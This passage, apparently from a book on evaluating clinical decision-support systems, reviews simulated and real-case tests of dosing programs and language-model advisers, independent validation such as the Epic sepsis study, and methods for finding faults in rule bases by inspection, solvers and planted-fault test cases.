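Simulation avoids the problem of missing answers, because researchers who invent the patients know the truth about each one. In *Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Pétermann, Rigamonti and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to compare a dosing program with a human specialist.

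The drug was imatinib, a cancer medicine. Too little in the blood may not control the disease, and too much is toxic. The program, Tucuxi-CDSS, combines rules with a statistical model of how the body handles the drug. The rules check the incoming data for mistakes, such as a blood sample dated before treatment started. The model then estimates the patient's drug level, and the program recommends a dose to bring the lowest level between doses into a target range of 1,100 to 2,000 nanograms per millilitre.

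The researchers simulated 60 patients and planted faults in the data of many of them, including swapped days and months, wrong doses and mislabelled samples. The program and the specialist, a pharmacist who heads a drug-monitoring unit, each had to flag suspicious data and recommend doses. The researchers then calculated each simulated patient's resulting drug level.

The program detected 53% of the data errors and the specialist 45%, but nearly all of that gap comes from how errors were defined. Six of the samples were taken at times that the program's model can handle but the specialist's method can't, so the researchers counted them as valid for the program and as errors for the specialist. On the 36 cases that were faulty for both, the percentages imply that the program detected 19 and the specialist 18, so each missed about half. The program also raised four false alarms, two of them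 on those six samples, while the specialist raised none.

The doses differed more. At the start, 13 of the 60 patients had a drug level in the target range. After the specialist's advice 22 did, and after the program's 33. The specialist was cautious and left 39 patients on their existing dose, whereas the program left only eight. That made the program more effective overall, but it also changed the dose of seven patients who didn't need it, and moved four others out of the target range. The specialist's changes did this to nobody. (Pétermann and colleagues list five harmful outcomes for the program and one for the specialist, because they include a patient whose level drifted out of range without any change of dose.)

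In a companion paper on the software, *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System*, Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues (2026) trace the four cases to bad data that the checks failed to stop. The program flags a blood level if it falls outside the range expected for most patients on that dose. A faulty measurement can easily fall inside that range, and the program then uses it to calculate a new dose. This explanation fits three cases well. In the fourth, the sample was taken at an awkward time but labelled correctly, so there was no planted error to catch, and ordinary measurement noise may be the cause.

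The program beat the specialist on the study's main measure, but 27 of the 60 patients still had the wrong amount of drug in their blood after its advice was followed. That number would be lower in a clinic with cleaner data. In the 39 cases that the researchers considered the fairest comparison, the program got 69% of patients into the correct range and the specialist got 41%.

The study favoured the program in some ways. The researchers generated the patients with the same statistical model that the program used to work out doses, so the program's assumptions about how the body handles imatinib were bound to be correct. With real patients, they might not be. The scoring also treated a level just outside the range as a failure, although specialists often tolerate one to avoid disrupting a stable patient. Finally, the study used only one specialist, which is not enough to measure expert performance.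 In the MYCIN evaluation, the five Stanford faculty members' scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5% on the same ten cases.

### Language-model advisers on real cases

Simulation works for drug levels because a few equations describe them fairly well. No such equations exist for a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and a long medical history, so researchers who test language models on such cases go back to asking experts.

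The best-known recent test resembles the third MYCIN study. Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*, April 2026) gave a model the written records of 76 real emergency patients, and physicians rated its diagnoses and those of attending doctors without knowing which were which. At triage, when least was known about the patient, the model gave the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the doctors in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates. By hospital admission, the model had reached 81.6%, according to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real World ER Patients* identifies the model as a preview of OpenAI's o1. It dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

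The model was therefore better than the doctors but still wrong about a third of the time at triage. Diagnosis is also only part of the job. Brodeur warned in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that a model might name the right disease but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured that kind of harm in *First, do NOHARM*. They built 100 cases across ten specialties from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case they listed plausible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale from harmful to necessary. A system made a potentially severe error if it recommended an option that all three had rated as severely harmful, or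 left out one whose omission all three considered severely harmful.

Twenty leading language models and four medical tools that look up references before answering made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The medical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because an answer that leaves out an urgent test can look complete. For comparison, recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. On these cases, 101 generalist physicians scored below the leading models, even when they had an AI assistant.

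The reference standard here looks much firmer than MYCIN's. The physicians agreed on 95.5% of the options they considered appropriate or inappropriate. Part of that agreement comes from a better method, since it is easier to agree about one test or drug than about a whole treatment plan. Part comes from the definition, which counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement. Part also comes from the choice of cases, because a case could enter the benchmark only if all the specialists reviewing it approved both the case and its recommended answer. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it excludes cases on which four experts want one drug and four want two.

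The severe-error rates could be off in either direction. If two physicians called an error severe and the third didn't, it counted as moderate, which lowers the rates. But another language model graded the answers, and it often marked an action as missing when the answer had only implied it, which could raise them. When physicians labelled a sample of answers, the model's labels agreed with theirs about as well as the physicians' labels agreed with each other.

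Wu and colleagues also changed case details that should not have affected the advice, and every model did worse. An expert system can also fail this way, since a changed detail can trigger a different rule, but a fact that appears in none of its rules cannot affect its answer.

Error rates are lower when the task is narrower. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on looking up facts in patients' records. An automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers wrong. A cancer specialist reviewed those 78 and found that 15 were correct, 15 contained unimportant errors and 48 contained clinically significant ones. The rate of clinically significant errors was therefore about 3%, but this is better read as a minimum, because the specialist reviewed only the answers the grader had rejected, and the grader may also have passed some wrong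 answers.

Accuracy also varies between tools on the same patients. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compared four systems on cases from a single hospital, and their accuracy at diagnosing heart failure ranged from 69.0% to 86.5%. A statement that "AI" is 80% accurate is therefore of little help to a hospital that has bought one product.

Even the format of the answers can change the result of a comparison between a system and experts. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model gave exact probabilities, while the specialists chose among four risk categories. In the main analysis, the model was no worse than the specialists at any stage of the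 illness. When the researchers converted the model's answers to the same four categories, they could no longer show that it was no worse in the first stage.

### Developers' figures and other people's

A developer that tests its own product makes all these choices about cases, graders and formats itself. O'Keefe and O'Leary give reasons for having someone else do the testing. A developer short of time or money can cut the testing first, and one with a stake in the system may not look very hard for its faults. If real cases are scarce and the developer has to make some up, it will be tempted to invent ones that suit the system. O'Keefe and O'Leary also dismiss asking the expert who supplied the rules to approve the result.

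Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals in the United States a statistical tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported a 76% to 83% chance that the tool would rate a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a figure of 63%, based on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

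A gap like that can arise even if the developer was honest. Sepsis has more than one definition, and a company and a hospital that use different ones will disagree about which of the tool's answers are correct. The patients differ too. But a hospital that relied on the company's figure would have expected the tool to perform much better than it did at Michigan, and could have discovered the problem only by checking the tool on its own patients.

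Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the product. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests through the automated connections that companies provide for programmers. They also tested about a tenth of the cases by hand on the products that doctors use, and wherever they could compare the two, the results by hand were worse. The two sets of tests took place at different times, so this is only a hint that automated tests may overstate how well the products perform for doctors.

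User satisfaction is no substitute for independent testing. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers to difficult questions from their own practice. Their satisfaction was unrelated to how accurate or relevant the cited literature was. They were about equally satisfied with the models' answers whether or not they knew a model had written them, so the study did not find the prejudice against computers that worried MYCIN's builders. Citations are only a rough guide to whether advice is sound, but a physician who can't tell good references from bad ones by reading the answer may have similar trouble with the advice.

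Some of the newest tools have so far been tested only in studies their developers paid for. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study, funded by Google's parent company, in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a nurse taking the same histories would have needed more or fewer corrections.

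## Which faults can be found by inspecting the rules?

Testing an expert system on cases requires somebody to know the right answers, and experts often disagree about the hard ones. Some faults can be found without any cases, by inspecting the rules. If one rule is to keep a patient in hospital and another is to send the same patient home, you don't need to know any medicine to see that something is wrong.

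The simplest way to inspect rules is to have an expert read them. Preece (2001), in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, cites a survey of developers in which this was the most common way of checking a system, and calls it arguably the least reliable. An expert reads the rules one at a time and can miss a conflict between rules that are hundreds of rules apart. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that compares the rules automatically, generally regarded as the first of its kind. Such programs search the text of the rules for anomalies, which are patterns that may indicate a fault, without running the system on a patient.

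### Six kinds of anomaly

Each tool has its own names for the anomalies. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) puts the anomalies in a common framework, which the definitions below mostly follow. The medical examples are invented.

Two rules conflict if both can apply to the same patient and their conclusions can't both hold:

- If the infection is severe, keep the patient in hospital.
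- If the patient is under 40, send the patient home.

A program won't treat "in hospital" and "at home" as contradictory conclusions unless someone declares them incompatible.

A rule is redundant if removing it would never change the system's final conclusions. The plainest case is a duplicate:

- If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis.
- If the patient has a stiff neck and a fever, suspect meningitis.

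A duplicate rule does no harm until someone updates one copy but not the other, or until an engine that uses certainty factors counts the same evidence twice.

One rule subsumes another if it reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions. Here the first rule subsumes the second, which adds nothing:

- If the patient has a fever, take a blood sample.
- If the patient has a fever and a cough, take a blood sample.

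In a circular chain, a conclusion depends on itself:

- If the infection is bacterial, the patient needs an antibiotic.
- If the patient needs an antibiotic, the infection is bacterial.

A backward-chaining engine could loop through these two rules forever unless it can get one of the facts from another source, such as a laboratory result.

A conclusion is unreachable if no patient could ever lead the system to it. The cause may be as small as a difference in wording:

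- If the patient's clearance is below 30, the patient is high-risk.
- If the patient is at high risk, alert a specialist.

The engine treats "high-risk" and "at high risk" as unrelated facts, so the specialist never gets an alert.

Finally, a rule is missing if some possible patient gets no answer at all. If an infection can be mild, moderate or severe, these two rules leave out the moderate ones:

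- If the infection is mild, give tablets.
- If the infection is severe, give an injection.

### Why an anomaly may not be a fault

An anomaly is a sign of a possible fault, but the program that reports it can't identify the cause. In the pair about blood samples, the second rule may just be unnecessary. But whoever wrote it may have meant to order a chest X-ray for patients who also have a cough, and typed the wrong test. The fault would then be a missing X-ray rule, and deleting the "redundant" rule would remove the only sign of it.

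Other anomalies are deliberate. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (Preece and Shinghal, 1994) describes a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada with one rule for four warning lamps and another for three of the same four. When all four lamps are lit, both rules apply, and they recommend replacing different parts. The system still gave the right advice, because the engine uses the first rule that fits and the designer had put the four-lamp rule first. The checking program had no information about how the engine used rule order, so it reported the pair. Preece and Shinghal concede that there was no error, but point out that the designer had hidden knowledge in the order of the rules, where the next person to edit them could easily miss it.

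Suwa and colleagues thought that a conflict, unlike redundancy or subsumption, was always a true error, but their own program allows two rules to conflict if one is a default. The engine uses a default rule only when every ordinary rule has failed.

### From tables to whole chains

Suwa and colleagues wrote their program for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. The program first groups rules that decide the same thing, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment. For each group, it lists every combination of the facts its rules mention and works out which rules apply to each combination.

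One set of seven rules determined the dose of Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug. The rules depended on three facts: whether the patient's blood counts were good enough for a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Each fact has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. Two combinations, both for patients with poor blood counts, had no rule. Another had two rules that gave the same dose. A fourth, for patients with poor blood counts in a later cycle that was the first since radiation, had two conflicting rules, because one reduced the dose because of the blood counts and the other didn't.

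The method has two weaknesses. First, the program proposes rules even for meaningless combinations. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the version of the article in the MYCIN builders' book, gives the examples of pregnant males and alcoholic infants. Second, every new yes-or-no fact doubles the size of the table. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its designers had already divided the rules by drug and treatment.

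A less demanding method is to compare the rules two at a time. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed that does this. It compares the conditions of every pair of rules, then their conclusions, and records whether they are the same, different or contradictory. If both match, the rules are duplicates. If the conclusions match and one rule has extra conditions, the other rule subsumes it. CHECK also records which rules' conclusions feed into other rules' conditions, and looks for loops.

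With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 570 rules make 162,165 comparisons, which is easy work for a computer. But CHECK counted two rules as conflicting only if their conditions were identical, and comparing pairs can't reveal a conflict that takes three rules to produce:

- If the patient's clearance is below 30, the patient is high-risk.
- If the patient is high-risk, refer the patient to a specialist.
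- If the infection is mild, do not refer the patient.

To find this fault, a program has to trace each conclusion back to the facts that can produce it. KB-Reducer, which Ginsberg built at AT&T Bell Laboratories, works upward from the rules that use only facts about the patient. It would record that a clearance below 30 makes a patient high-risk, and therefore leads to a referral. It would also record that a mild infection leads to no referral. It would then compare the two entries and report a possible contradiction, because a patient can have both a mild infection and a low clearance. EVA, a later Lockheed tool, works in the other direction. It starts with two incompatible conclusions and tries to prove both, noting which facts it would need.

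There can be too many combinations to work through. For any one conclusion, each fact may need to be true, need to be false, or not matter, so n facts give up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 850 billion for 25 facts. In practice, experts don't write rules that distinguish so many cases. Preece and colleagues report that KB-Reducer needed only 35,000 combinations for a knowledge base of 570 rules, though that still took ten hours on a 1980s computer. Ginsberg (1988) accepts in *Knowledge-Base Reduction* that any method guaranteed to find every inconsistency and redundancy will be hopelessly slow in the worst case, but he found his own method practical for fairly complex real systems.

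Missing rules are harder to find, because the program has to look for combinations that nobody wrote down. One knowledge base of 144 rules had 49 items of data with three possible values each. A full table would have 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³. COVER, a program by Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal, generated only about 11,000 combinations. It tries small combinations first, and if one of them has no rule, it skips the larger ones that contain it. It also combines only items that existing rules connect, so it won't find a missing rule that depends on a connection the experts never thought to make.

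Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, point out that no algorithm, however long it runs, can find every inconsistency in every knowledge base if the rules can use full first-order logic, with variables and statements about all or some objects. They also warn against checking the rules only together with the facts the system holds at the time, because a set of rules can look consistent until a particular new fact arrives.

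### Inspecting the three-rule system

The three-rule system from the first section is small enough to check by hand. For patients with a bacterial infection, the table has four rows:

| Penicillin allergy | Kidney clearance | Rules that apply | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 30 or above | 1 | Give drug A |
| No | Below 30 | 1 and 3 | Give drug A; do not give drug A |
| Yes | 30 or above | 2 | Give drug B |
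| Yes | Below 30 | 2 and 3 | Give drug B; do not give drug A |

The second row contains a conflict. The table method and tracing chains both find it, but CHECK would not, because Rules 1 and 3 have different conditions. The designer can dismiss the conflict, since Rule 3 is supposed to override Rule 1. But once Rule 3 has ruled out drug A, these patients get no drug at all, and a checker that accounted for the override would report a missing rule. It would also report that patients without an infection get no drug, even though they should get none.

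Now suppose that drug B also builds up in patients with poor kidneys, and that the expert forgot to mention it. The program finds nothing missing in the fourth row, because Rule 2 covers every patient with an infection and an allergy, whatever the clearance. It would detect the omission only if someone declared that drug B and a low clearance must never go together. It could then trace drug B back to an infection and an allergy, find that neither excludes a low clearance, and report the problem. Anyone who knew enough to make that declaration could have corrected Rule 2 instead, but the declaration is still worth making because it also applies to any rule about drug B added later.

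None of these methods can find the 30 that should have been 60. If you corrected the number and ran the checks again, the table would show 60 instead of 30, but it would have the same four rows, the same conflict and the same gap. The programs examine only the form of the rules, which is the same in the faulty rules and the correct ones, so they cannot determine whether a rule is true or lawful. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey from the mid-1990s, Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such programs, which have no knowledge of the real world.

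Plausible errors get through, but the program might catch a more extreme one. If the number had become 600, and the program had been given 200 as the maximum possible clearance, it could deduce that Rule 3 applies to everyone and that the system can never recommend drug A.

### What the programs found in working systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five knowledge bases that other people had built, including the Bell Canada system. The developers had already tested all five to their own satisfaction, usually on a large number of cases, and had delivered them to users. COVER still found anomalies in every one, and many of them were real errors, which the developers then corrected.

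The number of faults varied a good deal between systems. Preece's 2001 review lists 40 conflicts, 17 missing rules, five redundancies and four circular chains in DISPLAN, a planning system for the British health service with 405 rules and similar items. A NASA system with 170 such items had ten redundancies and none of the other faults. Preece and Shinghal suggest that the difference arose partly because DISPLAN's rules relied heavily on variables, which let one rule cover many situations but give a designer more opportunities for mistakes.

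The NASA system diagnosed faults in the jet-powered backpack that astronauts wore for spacewalks. One rule was supposed to report that a stabilising control called AAH had failed to correct a roll. It required AAH to be off and the gyroscope to be on, which could not happen together, so the rule could never apply and the system would not have reported that failure. The rule should have said "AAH on". COVER found the mistake because someone had declared the two settings incompatible.

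A conflict in DISPLAN was harder to see. Under one rule, a homeless patient would not be going home, and under another, every category in the home assessment was irrelevant for a homeless patient. Both rules were sensible, but "going home" was one of those categories, so the system could answer the same question with both "no" and "irrelevant". Another anomaly in DISPLAN was an older rule that the designers had not removed, although it became unnecessary when they introduced the general idea of an irrelevant assessment.

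Not every report was useful. Many subsumed rules were harmless because of the order in which the engine tried them, some of the loops were intentional, and many "missing" rules were for situations in which the system should do nothing. For example, COVER reported that the Bell Canada system had no rule for when a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it anyway. The system would never reach that case, because it asks about replacing the fuse only if the fuse has blown.

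The checks that needed the least computation proved the most valuable. They look for single conditions that no input or other rule can satisfy and for conclusions that nothing uses, as in the pair of rules about high-risk patients. Their running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules. Tracing whole chains was slower but never came near the theoretical worst case, mainly because the chains in these systems were short. Boeing ran a later version of KB-Reducer on seven of its own systems, with similar results. According to Preece's earlier survey, the program found a variety of faults and never reached the worst case, although it needed a great deal of computation.

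Such results show that the programs find real faults, but not how many they leave behind. For that, someone has to plant faults and count. In an experiment for the American nuclear industry, which Preece summarises, developers and experts searched two systems for planted faults. Groups with a checking program found almost twice as many as groups without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. With VERITE, an improved version of COVER, they found 59% of the faults. A program is clearly better than unaided reading, then, but these groups still missed two faults in five. (A French experiment, which belongs with the evidence on test cases, compared several checking programs on faults planted in an aerospace system.)

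Some researchers doubt that looking for missing rules is worthwhile. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* argues that a realistic system covers a huge number of possible combinations of facts, most of which may never occur, and that experts start to speculate when asked about cases outside their experience. A rule based on a guess could be worse than no rule, since a system that gives no answer at least sends the user elsewhere. The ONCOCIN program, however, did find rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Its tables each covered one drug and used a handful of facts that the specialist dealt with every day. The objection is much stronger for a program that combines dozens of facts from across medicine.

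### Solvers and language models

All these programs need rules in a formal language, but most of the rules people live by are in ordinary prose. A language model can read prose, but the evidence so far is that it does better with a logical solver than on its own. A logical solver is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) tests this on guidelines for patients with several diseases at once, where the advice for one disease may contradict the advice for another. Language models translate the guidelines into logic, and a solver called Z3 looks for conflicts and redundancies. Three language models working without the solver found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. One of them, GPT-5, had an F1 score of 0.298 (F1 combines missed conflicts and false alarms,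 and 1 is perfect). These figures imply that GPT-5 was usually right when it reported a conflict but missed more than four in five. The models were better at finding redundant rules, which tend to use similar words, than conflicting rules, which may have few words in common. Their F1 scores for redundancy were 0.50 to 0.62, against 0.729 for the version with the solver.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may miss less, but a solver still has the advantage of checking every combination the logic allows, which a model reading prose may not do. The weak point is the translation, because if the model writes 30 where the guideline has 60, the solver will work correctly from the wrong number. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses a similar method to turn policies into rules, tries to catch bad translations by slightly rewording the original clause to see whether the extracted rule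 is fragile.

A language model can also raise too many false alarms. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for clashes in a document that sets out how a language model should behave. A model asked only to find inconsistencies reported 221, of which three held up. A second step then required a model to describe a situation where both rules apply, show that no response could satisfy both, and show that the rest of the document didn't settle the matter. This cut the reports to 13, of which five held up. One was a clash between preserving a user's faulty computer code and returning code that runs. Each confirmed inconsistency cost about $11 to find with the extra step and $16 without it. Five is a small number, but the extra step cut the reports to a number that someone could reasonably read in an afternoon.

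The designers of the older programs learned much the same lesson. Suwa and colleagues wanted their program to display possible errors and let an expert decide which were real. This works only if the expert is still reading them when a real error comes up.

Sometimes the simplest way to find a conflict is to run the system. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, a small experiment from October 2026, researchers took a set of instructions for writing computer code and added a rule about data types that conflicted with an existing rule about invalid input. The two rules shared no vocabulary. When asked which existing rule the new one conflicted with, neither of two language models named the right one in five attempts. But when the researchers reran an input whose correct output they had recorded, a program that used to return 29.75 stopped with an error.

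## What do test cases catch, and what do they miss?

A test case is an input together with the answer the system ought to give. The rerun that made a program stop instead of returning 29.75 used one. Inspection covers only the form of the rules. A test case can catch a rule that is well formed but false, because it includes the right answer for a particular patient, which comes from outside the rules.

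Testers choose cases and find out the right answer to each. They run the system on the cases and compare its answers with the right ones. Where the two differ, they trace the failure to the fault that caused it and correct the fault. Then they rerun all the old cases, because a correction can break something that used to work.

Tracing a wrong answer to the rule that produced it is hard. *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) describes a way to automate it. Several experts and the system solve the same cases, and the experts then rate every answer without knowing who gave it. Each rule gets the average rating of the cases in which the system used it. If the experts preferred another answer over the rule's, the method treats the rule as "guilty" and rewrites it.

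In the three-rule system, this would identify the wrong rule as faulty. The patient with a clearance of 45 gets drug A from Rule 1, which is sound. The fault is in Rule 3, which never applied to this patient, so it gets no rating from this case. Rewriting Rule 1 might produce the right advice, but the 30 in Rule 3 would remain.

### Reaching the wrong number

Consider three patients with bacterial infections. One has no allergy and a clearance of 90, one has the allergy and a clearance of 90, and one has no allergy and a clearance of 20. Between them they cause all three rules to apply. The system gives drug A to the first and drug B to the second, and withholds drug A from the third, all of which is right. (The third patient still gets no drug at all, but that is a separate fault.)

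A test case can expose the wrong limit only if the patient has an infection, no allergy, and a clearance of at least 30 but below 60, and someone knows that this patient shouldn't get drug A.

Random sampling can easily miss such patients. Suppose they make up 2% of a clinic's patients. The chance that 15 patients picked at random include none of them is 0.98¹⁵, or 74%. With 38 patients it is still 46%.

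A tester who can read the rules can do much better by trying a case on each side of every number. For Rule 3 the cases are 29 and 30. The system withholds drug A at 29 and gives it at 30, and a kidney specialist would object to the advice at 30. If the limit were too high, say 80, the system would withhold drug A at 79 from a patient who should have it. Two cases for each number are therefore enough to catch a limit that is too low or too high, provided the expected answers are correct.

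Experts are surest about patients who are far from the true limit. A specialist who believes the limit is 60 will have no doubts about a patient at 30, but she might well accept a rule that set the limit at 55. The British and New Zealand limits for nitrofurantoin differed, so two competent specialists could have marked the same patient at 50 differently while each following official advice.

### Choosing the cases

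Testing every possible case is impractical because the number of cases grows too fast as inputs are added. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. An expert who took one minute to supply each right answer would need almost nine years of full-time work.

*Testing Expert Systems*, by Chang and Stachowitz, describes three ways to choose a smaller set of test cases. They worked at Lockheed on EVA, the checking tool that tries to prove incompatible conclusions.

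Testers can start from what the system is supposed to do. For example, an airline enquiry system should display a flight if there are seats, and otherwise print "No flight" or "Sold out". A tester would try routes with one flight, several flights and no flights, and would also try full flights on the first two kinds of route. Combining these categories produces a case that a less methodical tester could forget, in which one flight is full but another on the same route has seats.

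Testers can also start from the structure of the rules and choose cases until every rule has applied at least once. Or they can start from the definitions of the data and look for extremes. If the input is the three sides of a triangle, then sides of 1, 1 and 2 make a straight line and sides of 0, 0 and 0 make a point, and the system should reject both. In another of Chang and Stachowitz's examples, a rule describes pouring water into a two-gallon container. The rule works for one pour of two gallons. After a second pour, the container should overflow, but the faulty rule records that it contains four gallons.

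Rule coverage, the share of rules that a set of test cases triggers, is the usual measure of how thorough the tests are. Barr (1997), in *Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation*, points out that developers usually present test results as if they applied to the whole rule base, when they apply only to the parts the tests exercised. Her program TRUBAC draws the rules as a network and marks the links that each case uses. The easiest target is to reach every final conclusion once. A harder one is to reach every intermediate conclusion as well, and the hardest is to use every link in the network.

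When no test case reaches a rule, the developer and the expert decide why under Barr's method. The tests may be too narrow, the rule may be unnecessary, or it may contain a mistake that prevents it from ever applying. But good coverage doesn't show that the rules are right. The three patients with clearances of 90, 90 and 20 covered every rule without revealing the wrong limit.

Test cases that a program generates from the rules can also miss whatever the rules leave out. In *Investigating the Validity of a Test Case Selection Methodology*, Michels, Abel and colleagues tried this approach on a student's expert system for identifying 65 birds found in Florida. The system had 71 rules, but its 14 inputs allowed 35,108,736,000 combinations. Their program treated values as equivalent if they had the same effect on the conclusions, which reduced the combinations to 317 cases in which a conclusion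 should follow and 1,063 in which it should not.

They then planted 36 errors, one at a time, in copies of the system, and treated the original's answers as correct. The 317 cases exposed 26 of the errors. Adding the other 1,063 cases would have exposed seven more, mostly where a rule depended on a condition being false.

Of the three that remained, one was a superfluous rule that nothing else used. Another was a missing condition. The program that generated the cases filled in a default value for any input a rule didn't mention, and the default happened to be the value the missing condition would have required. The last was a deleted rule for one bird, and without that rule the program couldn't build a case for it. A birdwatcher with a list of local birds would have found the gap, so it makes sense to include some cases from people who haven't seen the rules.

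Michels and colleagues also found real faults while preparing the experiment. One rule tested for the colour "white" instead of "whitish". Because "white" wasn't a permitted value for that input, the rule could never apply. An inspection program might have caught that. Another rule was correct but did nothing until someone saved the knowledge base again without changing it. This was caused by a bug in the commercial shell, so no inspection of the rules could have revealed it.

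### Seventy-seven planted faults

The best comparison of testing with inspection is an experiment on GIBUS, an expert system that Electronique Serge Dassault developed for the European Space Agency. GIBUS monitors the batteries that power a satellite during the 35 to 40 minutes of each orbit it spends in the Earth's shadow. A battery that discharges too far wears out sooner and, in extreme cases, can produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite. GIBUS has 207 rules for detecting such problems and advising the operator.

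In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet (1997) ran three tools on each of three faulty copies of a stable reference version of GIBUS. Different people with experience of debugging expert systems planted the faults in each copy, 77 across the three, without considering what the tools could detect. SACCO, a consistency checker, looked for conflicts, loops and redundant rules. A simple completeness checker looked for facts and rules that had lost their expected place in the chain from input to conclusion. SYCOJET generated test cases.

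Together the tools found 16 of 26 faults in one copy, 22 of 26 in another and 17 of 25 in the third, or more than 60% in each. The combined results show which tools suited which faults.

| Kind of fault | Planted | Found by any tool | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute of an object | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
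| Wrong value (a word) | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, missing or extra condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Missing conclusion or similar | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 55 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

No tool found even 40% of the faults by itself. The completeness checker found 13 faults that the other tools missed, including all five of the missing rules that were found. Only testing found another 10, and only the consistency checker found another eight. At least two tools found each of the remaining 24. Preece and colleagues call this overlap quite small, although it is 44% of the 55 faults. Still, if they had left out any one of the tools, they would have missed at least eight faults.

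The fault in Rule 3 is a wrong number, and the tools found only one of the ten wrong numbers. Neither checker could detect this kind of fault, and SYCOJET chose its values at random instead of trying both sides of each limit. The result is worse than it looks, because the researchers compared every figure with the correct version's output and would have noticed even a tiny difference, which a human expert would probably miss.

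The test cases did poorly partly because their coverage was low. The largest of three sets had 38 cases and aimed to apply 46% of the rules, so most of the rules never ran. Better coverage would have taken far more computing time. Higher coverage generally exposed more faults, but in one of the copies, the 38 cases exposed fewer than a set of 29 that aimed for only 37.5%. The researchers could find no obvious reason.

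Testing also took the most work. For each copy, the researchers spent about two hours studying the consistency checker's reports, four hours on the completeness checker's, and two days on the test results. They spent one of those days identifying all the failures, and the other separating the original failures from those that followed from them and tracing the causes. Assuming eight-hour days, the consistency checker yielded about five faults per hour of analysis, the completeness checker about two, and testing about one every two hours. Generating the test cases took another two days of computer time. A modern computer would generate them much faster, but it wouldn't speed up the tracing much.

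Those figures leave out the most expensive part of testing, which is working out the expected answers. The correct version of GIBUS supplied them for free, and SYCOJET also generated the cases from it. A real project has no correct version, so it must pay experts to work out the answers, and they may disagree. However, an expert could have chosen more realistic cases than SYCOJET did, which might have exposed more faults.

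An earlier study at the University of Minnesota, which Preece and colleagues summarise, had different results. Testing by hand did very well, and a consistency checker did badly. The system had only 41 rules, so the testers could cover it exhaustively, and the checker only compared rules in pairs. Testing is therefore probably better for a very small system. For a system the size of GIBUS, it makes sense to run the checkers first, since they take little effort, and save the experts' time for faults that only test cases can expose.

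### Running the old cases again

Working out the right answers takes a lot of effort, but testers can reuse them. Chang and Stachowitz suggest storing the experts' judgements with the cases for whenever somebody modifies the system. Regression testing means rerunning old cases after a change to check that the system still answers them correctly.

If the test cases take a long time to run, testers can use the structure of the rules to see which cases matter most. Barr examined a small prototype system for diagnosing rheumatic diseases. Of the intermediate conclusions that can lead to rheumatoid arthritis, 57% can also lead to mixed connective tissue disease. Someone who changes the rules for rheumatoid arthritis should therefore rerun the cases for both diseases.

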